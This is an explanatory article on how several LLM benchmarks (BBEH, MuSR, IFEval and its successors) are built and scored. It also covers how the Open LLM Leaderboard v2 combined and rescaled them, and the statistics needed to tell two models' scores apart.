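By early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on BBH, and developers had stopped reporting BBH scores. Kazemi and colleagues, most of them at Google, built BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) to succeed it. They replaced each of the 23 BBH tasks with one they wrote or adapted to test the same kind of reasoning.

They replaced every task because the faults affected the whole set. Thirteen of the 23 tasks had five options or fewer. The questions were short, at about 700 characters on average, and took only a few steps to solve. Some tasks also had shortcuts. In one that asks what shape a set of drawing commands produces, three "draw a line" commands always meant a triangle.

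Making the old questions longer did not always make them harder. In one BBH task, a model must decide whether expressions such as "(not True) or False" are true. Kazemi and colleagues first tried much longer expressions, but their test model still did well because it treated each one as a line of Python code. They then replaced some of the "True"s and "False"s with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which a model has to judge before it can evaluate the whole expression.

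They revised each task until two of Google's models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental Gemini "Thinking" model, both scored below 70%. The result depends on the choice of models, as it does with the filter that Wang and colleagues used for MMLU-Pro, but these models were stronger, and the team changed the tasks instead of filtering questions. The finished set has 4,520 questions, with 200 for every task except one, which has 120. The inputs are about six times as long as in BBH.

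The headline score is an adjusted harmonic mean. If xᵢ is a model's percentage on task i, then

score = 23 / Σᵢ 1/(xᵢ + 1).

The added 1 prevents division by zero. A harmonic mean stays low if any task score is very low, so a model cannot make up for failing one task by excelling at another.

| Model (early 2025) | Share of all questions correct | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.4% | 2.4% |
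| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.9% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | about 35% | 6.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 54.2% | 44.8% |

DeepSeek R1 answered far more questions correctly than Gemini 2.0 Flash but had a lower headline score because it scored zero on two tasks. Those two zeros make up more than half of the sum in the formula. If it had scored 10% on each, its headline score would have been about 15%. Kazemi and colleagues found that the lowest scores mostly arose when a model ran on too long and its output degenerated before it gave an answer. A few such failures can therefore outweigh good results on most other tasks.

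BBEH has remained difficult for small models. *ReSyn* (2026) tests models of around 7 billion parameters on it. A model with extra training on computer-generated reasoning problems scored 14.29%, and the standard instruction-tuned model scored lower than a baseline that always gave the most common answer for the task.

### MuSR: an answer first, then a story

Sprague, Ye and colleagues (2023) designed *MuSR* to combine long, natural text with several steps of reasoning in the same question. People write such puzzles slowly, and the puzzles lose their value once models have seen them, so the team had GPT-4 write the stories while a program controlled the logic.

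In one murder mystery, a man called Mack has been killed with a nunchaku at a bungee-jumping site, and the suspects are Mackenzie and Ana. Before any story exists, the program picks one suspect as the murderer and gives that person a means, a motive and an opportunity. The innocent suspect gets only two of the three, plus a suspicious fact that has no bearing on the crime.

GPT-4 then expands each of these facts into a tree. It supports a statement with two facts that will appear in the story and one piece of common sense that won't. It may then support the new facts in the same way. In this example, the story says that Mackenzie bought a nunchaku the week before and has trained with it. The reader has to supply the common sense that someone with the weapon and the training could have used it to kill. Simple checks reject a branch that gives too much away, for instance by using the word "motive".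 If GPT-4 fails the checks three times, the program cuts that branch short. An average murder mystery involves ten reasoning steps and nine unstated pieces of common sense.

Finally, GPT-4 turns the facts into prose one suspect at a time, because it tended to drop facts when it wrote the whole story at once. In the story, Mack has mocked Ana's faith, and Ana left for the site in the same car as him and cleans that car obsessively. But nothing connects her to the weapon, so the answer is Mackenzie.

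The other two tasks use the same method with different rules. In object placements, people move things while others may or may not be watching, and the question is where a certain person would look for an item. The answer is the last place that person saw it put, or its original place if they saw no move. In team allocation, a manager must divide three people between two jobs. The program gives each person a hidden skill score of 0, 1 or 2 for each job and each pair a score for how well they work together. The best allocation's total must be at least two points higher than any other's. The story conveys the scores only through anecdotes about past work and friendships.

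| Task | Items | Options | Chance level | People, majority of three | GPT-4, method explained | GPT-4, method and one solved example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries | 250 | 2 | 50.0% | 94.1% | 80.4% | 86.0% |
| Object placements | 256 | up to 5 | 24.6% | 95.0% | 60.9% | 72.3% |
| Team allocation | 250 | 3 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 68.4% | 88.4% |

Accuracy is the only score. Hugging Face lists five options for object placements, which would give a chance level of 20%. Sprague and colleagues report a chance level of 24.6%, which implies that some of these questions have fewer than five options. The stories vary in length more than the usual description of "about 1,000 words" suggests. In a sample of 25 per task, they averaged about 900 words for murder mysteries, 780 for object placements and 500 for team allocation.

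The human baseline comes from four of the paper's authors and three undergraduates who had not seen the data. Three people answered each of 34 murder mysteries, 40 object placements and 34 team allocations, using the same explanation of the method that the models received. The table gives the score for their majority vote. Individuals averaged between 90% and 95%, which is the fairer comparison with a model that answers once. GPT-4 was well behind on object placements, but with a solved example it came within about seven points of individuals on the other two tasks.

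In these 2023 results, GPT-4 benefited more from being told how to solve the problems than from being prompted to reason step by step. An ordinary chain of thought changed its scores by about one point at most, while explaining the method raised its score from 65.6% to 80.4% on murder mysteries and from 41.8% to 60.9% on object placements. A low MuSR score from a plain prompt may therefore mean that the model lost track of the story, or that it chose the suspect with the strongest motive because the prompt didn't say that all three conditions must hold.

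Sprague and colleagues also tried to rule out shortcuts. Choosing the suspect with the longer chapter gave exactly 50% on murder mysteries, which is chance. On object placements, choosing the location the story mentions most often gave 35.9%. This is 11 points, or about four standard errors, above chance, although they call it close to chance. It is also higher than the scores they report for Llama-2-7B and all three versions of the Vicuna model. A modest score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a model can work out what the characters know.

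### IFEval: instructions with a test attached

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model follows instructions, without relying on people or another model to judge. It uses only 25 types of instruction, all of which a short program can check, such as using a keyword a certain number of times, writing a minimum number of words, avoiding commas, replying in a certain language and ending with an exact phrase.

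The set has 541 prompts. The team started with basic requests and added one to three instructions to each. A language model then helped to remove illogical combinations, such as a request for five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, and rephrased the rest for variety. Finally, people checked and edited every prompt.

One prompt asks for a haiku about a lion, with the words "forests" and "riddle" and no commas. Suppose a model begins with "Sure, here is your haiku:" and then writes "Lion in forests / a riddle with golden eyes / silence moves the grass". Both keywords appear, but the comma after "Sure" breaks the rule against commas.

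For the strict score, the program checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it. For the loose score, it also checks seven altered versions, to allow for harmless additions. It makes these by removing the first line, the last line, the asterisks that mark bold and italic text, or any combination of the three. An instruction counts as followed if any version passes. The haiku passes under the loose score because it has no comma once its first line is removed.

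| | Keywords | No commas | Instruction level | Prompt level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | pass | fail | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Loose | pass | pass | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

Instruction-level scores count each instruction separately, while prompt-level scores give the model a point only if it follows all the instructions, so they are usually lower. The same reply can score 0%, 50% or 100%, depending on which of the four scores an evaluator reports. The loose rule can also pass replies that break their instructions. For example, a reply that exceeds its word limit may pass once the program has removed a long first line. Because the program tests each instruction separately, a reply can also pass when different versions of it satisfy different instructions, even if no single version satisfies them all.

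On IFEval in 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% at the strict prompt level and 85.4% at the loose instruction level. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 43.1% and 59.1%. Zhou and colleagues give no human baseline for comparison, and IFEval has no clear chance level. For example, one prompt contains a question about who built the first artificial ice rink and a limit of fewer than 487 words, which almost any sensible answer would meet by accident.

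None of the four scores measures the quality of the reply. In the lion example, the program does not check whether the reply is a haiku or mentions a lion, so the two words "forests riddle" would earn full marks on every score.

### After IFEval

IFEval soon became too easy. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that many leading models score above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters. They suspected that developers had trained models on the same 25 types of instruction, and several technical reports describe training data made for this purpose. Their replacement, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new types of instruction, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. At launch, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

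Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult instructions, so the drop alone does not prove that models had overfitted to IFEval. Their training experiments are better evidence. In one, they trained a model on IFEval's types of instruction but with different numbers, for example a limit of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. It did consistently worse than a model trained on the same range as the test, so at least part of what the models learned was specific to the values used in training.

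The same experiments show that a model can get better at following instructions while the overall quality of its replies falls. Pyatkin and colleagues took Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at an intermediate stage of its training and rewarded it whenever a program confirmed that it had followed an instruction. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the overall quality of replies, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. A second model, which had no earlier training as a chatbot, reached 87.8% on IFEval but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, models trained this way tend to obey the restriction at the expense of the recipe's quality.

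Researchers still use IFEval alongside IFBench. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports both, along with FollowBench, which uses a language model to judge whether responses follow instructions that a program cannot check, such as those about style. Among IFEval's other successors, M-IFEval adds rules specific to French, Japanese and Spanish, as *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) describes, and *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests instructions that go against the habits a model acquired in training.

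### What "reasoning" means in each set

Reasoning in MATH means finding a method, since each problem states all the information needed to solve it. In BBH's algorithmic tasks, the method is usually obvious, and the difficulty is in carrying it out while keeping track of the steps. Many of BBH's language tasks require a judgement that a person would make immediately but might struggle to justify, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic or which film to recommend.

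MuSR requires the model to collect evidence from a long text, add common sense that the text leaves out and then apply a rule. The last step is easy to automate. On team allocation, GPT-4 got 77.2% when it wrote a program to add up the scores and 68.4% when it reasoned in words. Most of the remaining difficulty must come from inferring the scores from the anecdotes. IFEval requires little reasoning of these kinds, although a strict limit can force a model to plan its wording.

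Improvement in one kind of reasoning need not carry over to another. The clearest evidence comes from BBEH, which tests the same models on many kinds of task. OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, scored 90.0% on counting objects in a long list, where GPT-4o scored 6.5%, and 68.5% on fitting meetings into several people's calendars, where GPT-4o scored zero. But the two models tied at 54.0% on questions about cause and effect, and o3-mini scored lower than GPT-4o on recognising sarcasm (24.0% against 38.5%) and choosing the funniest caption for a cartoon (16.0% against 23.0%).

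## How six benchmarks became one leaderboard score

The first Open LLM Leaderboard, which opened in 2023, also averaged six benchmarks. By June 2024 Hugging Face had found faults in most of them. The best open models had reached the human baselines on MMLU, ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage). Some developers had fine-tuned models on collections that included GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) or TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. MMLU's answer key contained errors. GSM8K's scoring set-up wrongly treated a colon as the end of the reply, which cut off models that wrote an introductory phrase before calculating. Several models, mostly from 01.AI, scored zero because of this and later did well on MATH.

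Hugging Face replaced all six. It gave four criteria for the new benchmarks: high-quality questions, reliable and fair metrics, little contamination in models at the time, and skills that its users cared about.

The case for the new sets was weakest on contamination. MATH had been public for three years, and OpenAI's enlarged training set already included most of MATH's Level 5 test problems. However, GPQA's builders restrict access to the questions and ask people not to reprint them, and MuSR was less than a year old.

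### The settings

The table combines Hugging Face's launch post with the settings in Hugging Face's documentation.

| Benchmark | Ability it was chosen for | Solved examples | Measure | Options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 5 | Accuracy | 10 |
| GPQA | Knowledge | 0 | Length-adjusted accuracy | 4 |
| MuSR | Reasoning over long texts | 0 | Length-adjusted accuracy | 2, 5 or 3, by task |
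| BBH | Mathematics, and agreement with human preference | 3 | Length-adjusted accuracy | 2 to 19, by subtask |
| MATH, Level 5 | Mathematics | 4 | Exact match | none |
| IFEval | Instruction following | 0 | Strict accuracy, by prompt and by instruction | none |

The documentation calls the measure adjusted for option length "normalized accuracy". Hugging Face then applied a separate rescaling for random guessing, which is also called normalisation.

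Sources disagree about how many solved examples models were given for MATH. The documentation lists four, but a February 2025 Hugging Face post describes a "5-shot approach". Four is more likely to be right, because it is also the number in *Leaderboard evaluations*, the notes that accompany the code. Those notes come from EleutherAI, the research group behind the LM Evaluation Harness, which ran the tests.

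The documentation lists two measures for IFEval, but the leaderboard has only one column for it. In a forum thread, *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a user called schnell18 could not work out how Meta's Llama-2-7B scored 25.19. The model had followed all the instructions in 18.48% of prompts, and had followed 31.89% of the individual instructions. Another user, Chahnwoo, noticed that 25.19 is the mean of these two percentages.

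The leaderboard's GPQA score pools all three of EleutherAI's GPQA tasks, which are the extended set (546 questions), the main set (448) and the Diamond set (198). These sets are nested, so each Diamond question counts three times. Published scores fit this pool of 1,192 answers. Llama-2-7B's score of 2.24, for example, matches 318 correct answers after rescaling, and the score of 7.38 that a user queried in *How to calculate GPQA score?* matches 364.

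The 24 BBH subtasks count equally, so logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects, which have three versions each, together make up a quarter of the BBH score.

### No room to reason

EleutherAI's notes mark only IFEval and MATH as "generative", meaning the model writes an answer. The harness scored the other four by likelihood. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains that on BBH it took the option letter with the highest probability, so a model could not fail to answer, decline to answer or write out any reasoning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) criticises the leaderboard for generally giving no credit for "I don't know" on MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval and BBH.

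The lack of a chain of thought matters most for MMLU-Pro, whose builders designed it to reward one. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 72.6% with a chain of thought and 53.5% when it answered directly. Hugging Face did not accept closed models such as GPT-4o, but a model that scored 53.5% under the leaderboard's method would have appeared there as 48.3, because the leaderboard also subtracted the benefit of guessing. Its developer could honestly have published 72.6% for the same model on the same questions. A leaderboard score on MMLU-Pro is therefore not comparable with the score in a model's own report, unless the report used the same settings.

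According to Hugging Face's *FAQ*, anyone who submitted a model could also choose whether to format the prompts with a chat template. Verma's experiment on MMLU, in which a chat template pushed likelihood scores below chance, suggests that this choice could greatly affect some models' scores.

### Rescaling for random guessing

Hugging Face converted each raw percentage before averaging:

normalised score = (raw − chance) / (100 − chance) × 100

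Random guessing then scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. A raw score below chance also becomes 0. The FAQ gives the random baseline as the lower bound, and the code that a maintainer posted in *How to calculate GPQA score?* sets negative values to zero. IFEval and MATH have a lower bound of 0, so normalisation does not change their scores.

For BBH and MuSR, Hugging Face rescaled each subtask's score separately, then averaged the results. In *Raw results to normalized results*, a maintainer explained this to Ilyasch2, who had tried several formulas on the overall MuSR score without success. Suppose a model gets 60% on murder mysteries, 40% on object placements and 50% on team allocation. With chance levels of 50%, 20% and 33.3%, its normalised scores are 20, 25 and 25, and its MuSR score is 23.3.

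The launch post illustrates the effect on rankings with two models and two tests, one requiring written answers and the other with two options per question.

| | Written test | Two-option test, raw | Raw average | Two-option test, normalised | Normalised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 52 | 26 | 4 | 2 |
| Model B | 10 | 40 | 25 | 0 | 5 |

Model A leads on raw scores and Model B leads on normalised ones. The post has the same ranking, but it lists the two-option scores as 0 for A and about 1 for B, which its formula does not produce.

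The reversal depends on setting negative values to zero. Without that rule, Model B would score −20 on the two-option test and −5 on average, and Model A would still lead. The post calls 40% "an unlucky random score", which is reasonable for a short test. On 250 questions, though, 40% is more than three standard errors below chance, so a systematic problem is a more likely cause, such as a prompt format that biases the model towards one letter. The rule hides such a problem because the affected model gets the same score as one that guesses at chance level.

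It also means that guessing scores slightly more than zero on average, because above-chance results raise the score but below-chance results can't take it below zero. After rescaling, a random guesser would average about 2.5 on the 250 murder mysteries and about 1.8 on team allocation. On object placements the average would be nearly 6, mainly because the leaderboard's rescaling treated every question as having five options when some have fewer. The average for MuSR as a whole would be about 3.4, so Llama-2-7B's published score of 3.76 is hardly evidence that it can solve the puzzles.

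MMLU-Pro has a milder version of the same problem. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, ekurtic pointed out that not every question has ten options. The maintainers agreed but kept 10% as the chance level for consistency. If the true level is about 10.8%, a random guesser gets just under one point from the error. ekurtic proposed separately rescaling each group of questions with the same number of options. The maintainers liked the idea but later closed the discussion for inactivity.

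By contrast, Hugging Face subtracted nothing from IFEval scores, although a reply can satisfy some instructions by accident. Llama-2-7B's six scores were 25.19 on IFEval, 10.35 on BBH, 9.57 on MMLU-Pro, 3.76 on MuSR, 2.24 on GPQA and 1.21 on MATH, for an average of 8.72. Nearly half of its total came from IFEval. The model was not trained as a chatbot, so much of its IFEval score may reflect instructions that are easy to satisfy by accident.

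### What one question was worth

Each benchmark supplied a sixth of the final average, whatever its size. The effect of a single question therefore depended on how many others shared its sixth, and on the rescaling, which multiplies a raw gain by 1/(1 − c), where c is the chance level as a fraction. For a benchmark of n questions without subtasks, one more correct answer raised the final average by

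100 / (6 × n × (1 − c)) points,

provided that the model was already scoring above chance. For MMLU-Pro, this is 100 / (6 × 12,032 × 0.9), or 0.0015 points. The table extends the calculation to the other sets, using the subtask structure of BBH and MuSR and the triple counting in GPQA.

| Benchmark | Questions | Multiplier from rescaling | Value of one more correct answer, in points of the final average | Compared with MMLU-Pro |
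|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 1.11 | 0.0015 | 1 |
| BBH | 5,761 | 1.06 to 2 | 0.003 to 0.008 | 2 to 5 times |
| MATH, Level 5 | 1,324 | 1 | 0.013 | 8 times |
| GPQA | 546 | 1.33 | 0.019 to 0.056 | 12 to 36 times |
| IFEval | 541 | 1 | 0.025 to 0.045 | 17 to 29 times |
| MuSR | 756 | 1.25 to 2 | 0.027 to 0.044 | 18 to 29 times |

The lower GPQA figure is for a question that appears only in the extended set, and the higher one is for a Diamond question. The lower IFEval figure is for a prompt with one instruction and the higher one is for a prompt with three, assuming the model goes from failing all of a prompt's instructions to following all of them.

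Weighting the six benchmarks equally is still defensible. If every question had counted the same, MMLU-Pro would have made up 57% of the average, and the leaderboard would mostly have measured academic knowledge. But equal weighting also makes a large part of the score depend on a few hundred questions each from GPQA, IFEval and MuSR.

The multiplier used in normalisation depends only on a benchmark's chance level. It doubles a raw gain of one point on murder mysteries because they have two options, however easy or hard they are. It leaves the same gain unchanged on MATH, which had some of the lowest scores. In InfoQ's *Hugging Face Upgrades Open LLM Leaderboard v2 for Enhanced AI Model Comparison*, Alina Lozovskaia, one of the maintainers, says that normalisation gives more weight to harder benchmarks, where models perform close to random. That description does not quite match the formula,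 which takes no account of how well models perform.

Normalisation changes which benchmarks look hard. At launch, MATH and MMLU-Pro had the lowest raw average scores. After rescaling, the lowest were MATH and GPQA, because most models got about a quarter of the GPQA questions right, which is what guessing would achieve.

### The launch ranking

Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct came first in June 2024 with an average of 43.02, followed by Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct with 36.67. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, 01.AI's Yi-1.5-34B-Chat and Cohere's Command R+ took the next three places. Some models moved by as many as 59 places from their rank on the old leaderboard, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. Because the questions, settings and rescaling all changed together, these moves do not show how much of the old ranking was due to contamination.

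The 6.35-point gap between the top two was large. To close it on one benchmark alone, Llama would have needed about 4,100 more correct answers on MMLU-Pro or 114 more on GPQA Diamond.

GPQA lowered the instruction-tuned Llama's average. The model scored 4.92 on it, while its base model scored 19.67, or about 29% against 40% in raw accuracy. If the tuned model had matched its base, its average would have been about 2.5 points higher. Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's instruction tuning had damaged the model's expert knowledge. It is also possible that tuning left this knowledge intact but changed the probabilities the model assigned to the options, since it had been trained to write full replies and the harness used only those probabilities. Both explanations fit the two scores, but a test with written answers could show which is right.

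MATH scores from this period need particular caution, because they come from the answer checker that Hugging Face replaced in February 2025.

### Retirement

The leaderboard listed 4,576 models when it stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that the maintainers stopped because models were improving at reasoning and at agentic work (using tools to carry out a task over many steps), and the six benchmarks did not assess these abilities.

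This is plainly right for agentic work. For reasoning, the settings were at least part of the cause. Models that reason at length before answering could use that ability only on MATH and IFEval, because on the other four benchmarks the harness took their answers before they could write anything. They would have done better on MMLU-Pro with a chain of thought, but generating long answers to 12,032 questions for thousands of models would have taken far more computing time.

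burtenshaw announced the closure to Hugging Face's users the next day and recommended several community leaderboards in its place, including Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' replies. One commenter objected that these mostly cover the big providers' models, which left small developers with nowhere to compare their own.

Hugging Face's *Leaderboards and Evaluations* describes a system that shows scores on individual benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, on a model's page when someone publishes them in the model's repository. Hugging Face has not built another average like the leaderboard's. Showing separate scores avoids the problems of averaging but loses the leaderboard's main advantage, that one team ran every model in the same way.

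### Composite scores in late 2026

Several of the six sets continued to appear in other composites. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that HELM Capabilities includes MMLU-Pro, GPQA and IFEval. The testing company Artificial Analysis also used some of the sets in its Intelligence Index but has since dropped them all. It removed MATH-500 in August 2025, MMLU-Pro in January 2026 and GPQA Diamond in September 2026. It added IFBench, the successor to IFEval, in August 2025 and removed it in June 2026, although it still runs the test separately. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* explains that the company dropped MMLU-Pro and two other tests in January because the best models had largely mastered them.

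Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, has nine parts in four categories of equal weight.

| Category | Benchmark | What the model does | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produces files for long business projects | 91 | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carries out workflows across business software | 657 | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
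| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of open-source projects | 132 | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes tasks through a command line | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Completes scientific tasks through a command line | 70 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recalls facts without inventing them | 3,000 | 15% |
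| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers knowledge and reasoning questions | 1,000 | 10% |

Artificial Analysis lists none of the nine as multiple choice, so the index has little need to correct for guessing. It also gives models some credit for not guessing, because a third of AA-Omniscience's weight depends on how rarely a model gives a false answer.

A single question still counts for more in some tests than in others. One CritPt problem is worth 0.25 points of the index, 25 times as much as one HLE-Diamond question, which is worth 0.01. Many of the tests are small because agentic tasks take a long time to build and run, and Artificial Analysis repeats several of the tests three or five times per model.

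The Artificial Analysis index also still rescales scores, but in a different way. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess that rates each model by its results in comparisons with others. Artificial Analysis fixes one reference model, GPT-5.5 at its medium setting, at 1,000 and converts the ratings with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2,000, limited to the range from 0 to 1. The reference model therefore gets 25%, and a gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. If the company had divided by 1,000 instead, the same gain would add 1.5. An Elo scale has no natural end points, so the company has to choose them, whereas the Open LLM Leaderboard could set 0 at the chance level and 100 at a perfect score.

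Changing the index's tests and weights can keep it useful for frontier models, but its scores are comparable only within a version. GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 with 51 points in January 2026. By November, Artificial Analysis had changed the tests or their weights four times, so a score of 51 on the current version would mean something different. The Open LLM Leaderboard kept the same six sets for nine months, which made its thousands of entries far easier to compare, but by the end the sets no longer measured what its users wanted to know.

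## How many questions it takes to tell two models apart

Two models with similar scores might swap places on a different set of questions, or on a second attempt at the same ones. Statistical theory gives the typical size of these chance variations and the number of questions needed to tell the models apart despite them. Few benchmark papers use it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that, of more than 400 benchmark papers, 16% include any statistics. Most of the formulas in this section come from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which adapted them from other sciences.

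### What an error bar refers to

Miller assumes that a benchmark's questions were drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole population, and the error bar shows how far off that estimate is likely to be.

None of the six sets is a random sample of all questions of its kind. The questions or tasks in MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and BBH were selected partly because certain models or people had done badly on them. MuSR comes closest to a random draw, because its program can keep generating new puzzles, though only of three kinds. MATH-500 is a random sample, but only of the MATH test set.

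One reply is that the selection procedure defines the population. Putting more raw questions through MMLU-Pro's filter would have produced more questions of the same sort, and the existing ones are a fair sample of those. This defence is reasonable, but it narrows what an error bar covers. An error bar on GPQA Diamond then applies to further questions by similar writers that pass the same checks, not to science in general. It also leaves out any fault that all the questions share, such as a prompt format that confuses the model.

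The alternative is to treat the questions as fixed. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) recommends this when the benchmark itself is of interest, because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same questions. The US standards agency NIST calls the score on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and the score on the wider population "generalized accuracy" in *New Report*, which summarises *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). An error bar for benchmark accuracy reflects only the variation in a model's answers, so it is narrower than one for generalized accuracy, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. With likelihood scoring, a model gives the same answer every time, so the error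 bar for benchmark accuracy is zero and any difference between two models' scores on those questions is exact.

Most people who consult a leaderboard want to use a model on something other than the test, so they usually need generalized accuracy. Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes an exception for tests whose questions matter in themselves, such as a driving theory exam with a published list of questions.

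### Two sources of error in one score

Let sᵢ be a model's score on question i, n the number of questions and s̄ the average score. If the questions are independent and each score has variance Var(s), their average has variance Var(s)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

SE = √(Var(s) / n)

When every answer is either right or wrong, Var(s) is s̄(1 − s̄). A model that scores 50% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions therefore has a standard error of √(0.25/198), or 3.6 points. The same score on MMLU-Pro has a standard error of 0.46 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so on Diamond it runs from 43% to 57%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

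Miller splits each score into two parts, sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ. Here xᵢ is the average the model would get over many attempts at question i, and εᵢ is the luck of one attempt. The variance splits in the same way:

Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]

Var(x), the question variance, arises because some questions are harder for the model than others. σᵢ² is the variance of εᵢ, and its average over the questions, E[σᵢ²], is the answer variance. Suppose the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Then the question variance is 1/12 and the answer variance, the average of x(1 − x), is 1/6, which add up to 1/4.

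Asking each question K times and averaging the results reduces only the answer variance:

SE = √((Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]/K) / n)

In Miller's evenly spread example, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance between questions remains.

The balance between the two parts differs from task to task. NIST gives an example from BBH, where a group of models averaged about 83% both on questions about a table of penguins and on judging whether arguments are valid. The models answered each penguin question more consistently than each argument question, but their performance varied more between penguin questions. Extra attempts at each question would therefore improve the measurement more on the argument task, while extra questions would improve it more on the penguin task.

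Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, to remove answer variance. On a true-or-false test with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model at temperature zero always gives its likelier answer, so each xᵢ becomes 0 or 1 and the question variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The Open LLM Leaderboard's likelihood scoring had the same effect, because it gave a full point when the correct option was the likeliest and nothing otherwise. Miller suggests giving the model credit equal to the probability it assigns to the correct option, which removes the answer variance without rounding each xᵢ to 0 or 1.

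### Comparing models on the same questions

If two models answer different questions, the standard error of the gap between them is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). If they answer the same questions, an evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and treat the differences as a single sample:

SE = √(Var(s_A − s_B) / n)

Var(s_A − s_B) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)

The covariance, Cov(x_A, x_B), is large when the two models tend to answer the same questions correctly. The only extra step in this paired comparison is keeping the results for each question.

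*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) includes an example that shows the benefit of pairing. On HellaSwag's 10,042 questions, Gemma-7B beat Llama-3-8B by 0.46 points. Only Gemma was right on 295 questions, only Llama was right on 249, and both were right or both were wrong on the other 9,498. The paired standard error depends almost entirely on the 544 disagreements and is about √544 / 10,042, or 0.23 points. Calculated from the two total scores alone, it would be 0.54 points. The gap is about two standard errors in the paired analysis and less than one in the unpaired analysis. The paired result is still borderline, with a p-value of 0.049 from one standard test and 0.054 from another.

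The paired test can also be interpreted without assuming a population of questions. Suppose a fair coin toss had decided which model was right on each of the 544 disagreements. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 295 to 249. Sida Wang shows that this "sign test" gives almost the same answer as imagining a new draw of questions, so it can reassure someone who doubts that the questions were drawn at random, although no chance is actually involved when a model always gives the same answers.

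### The minimum detectable difference

An evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm declares two models different when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a real gap δ to pass that threshold 80% of the time, it must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, so δ must be 2.80 standard errors. Solving for the number of questions gives Miller's formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

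Here ω² is the question variance of the difference, Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B). σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' answer variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. Solving the same formula for δ with n fixed gives the minimum detectable difference.

The table uses Miller's illustrative values, ω² = 1/9 and σ_A² = σ_B² = 1/6.

| Benchmark | Questions | Minimum detectable difference, one answer each | Ten answers each |
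|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 1.7 points | 1.0 |
| BBH | 6,511 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| MATH, Level 5 | 1,324 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| MuSR | 756 | 6.8 | 3.9 |
| IFEval | 541 | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| GPQA, main set | 448 | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 13.3 | 7.6 |

Miller works out the case of 198 questions himself and prints 13.2 and 7.5, slightly below what the formula gives.

These figures are not thresholds for significance. An observed gap of 9.3 points on GPQA Diamond would already be significant at the 5% level, but the test would miss a real gap of ten points 44% of the time.

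Miller also recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, because 969 are enough to detect a three-point gap. The 969 figure assumes no answer variance. With one answer per question and an answer variance of 1/6 for each model, detecting the same gap takes about 3,900 questions.

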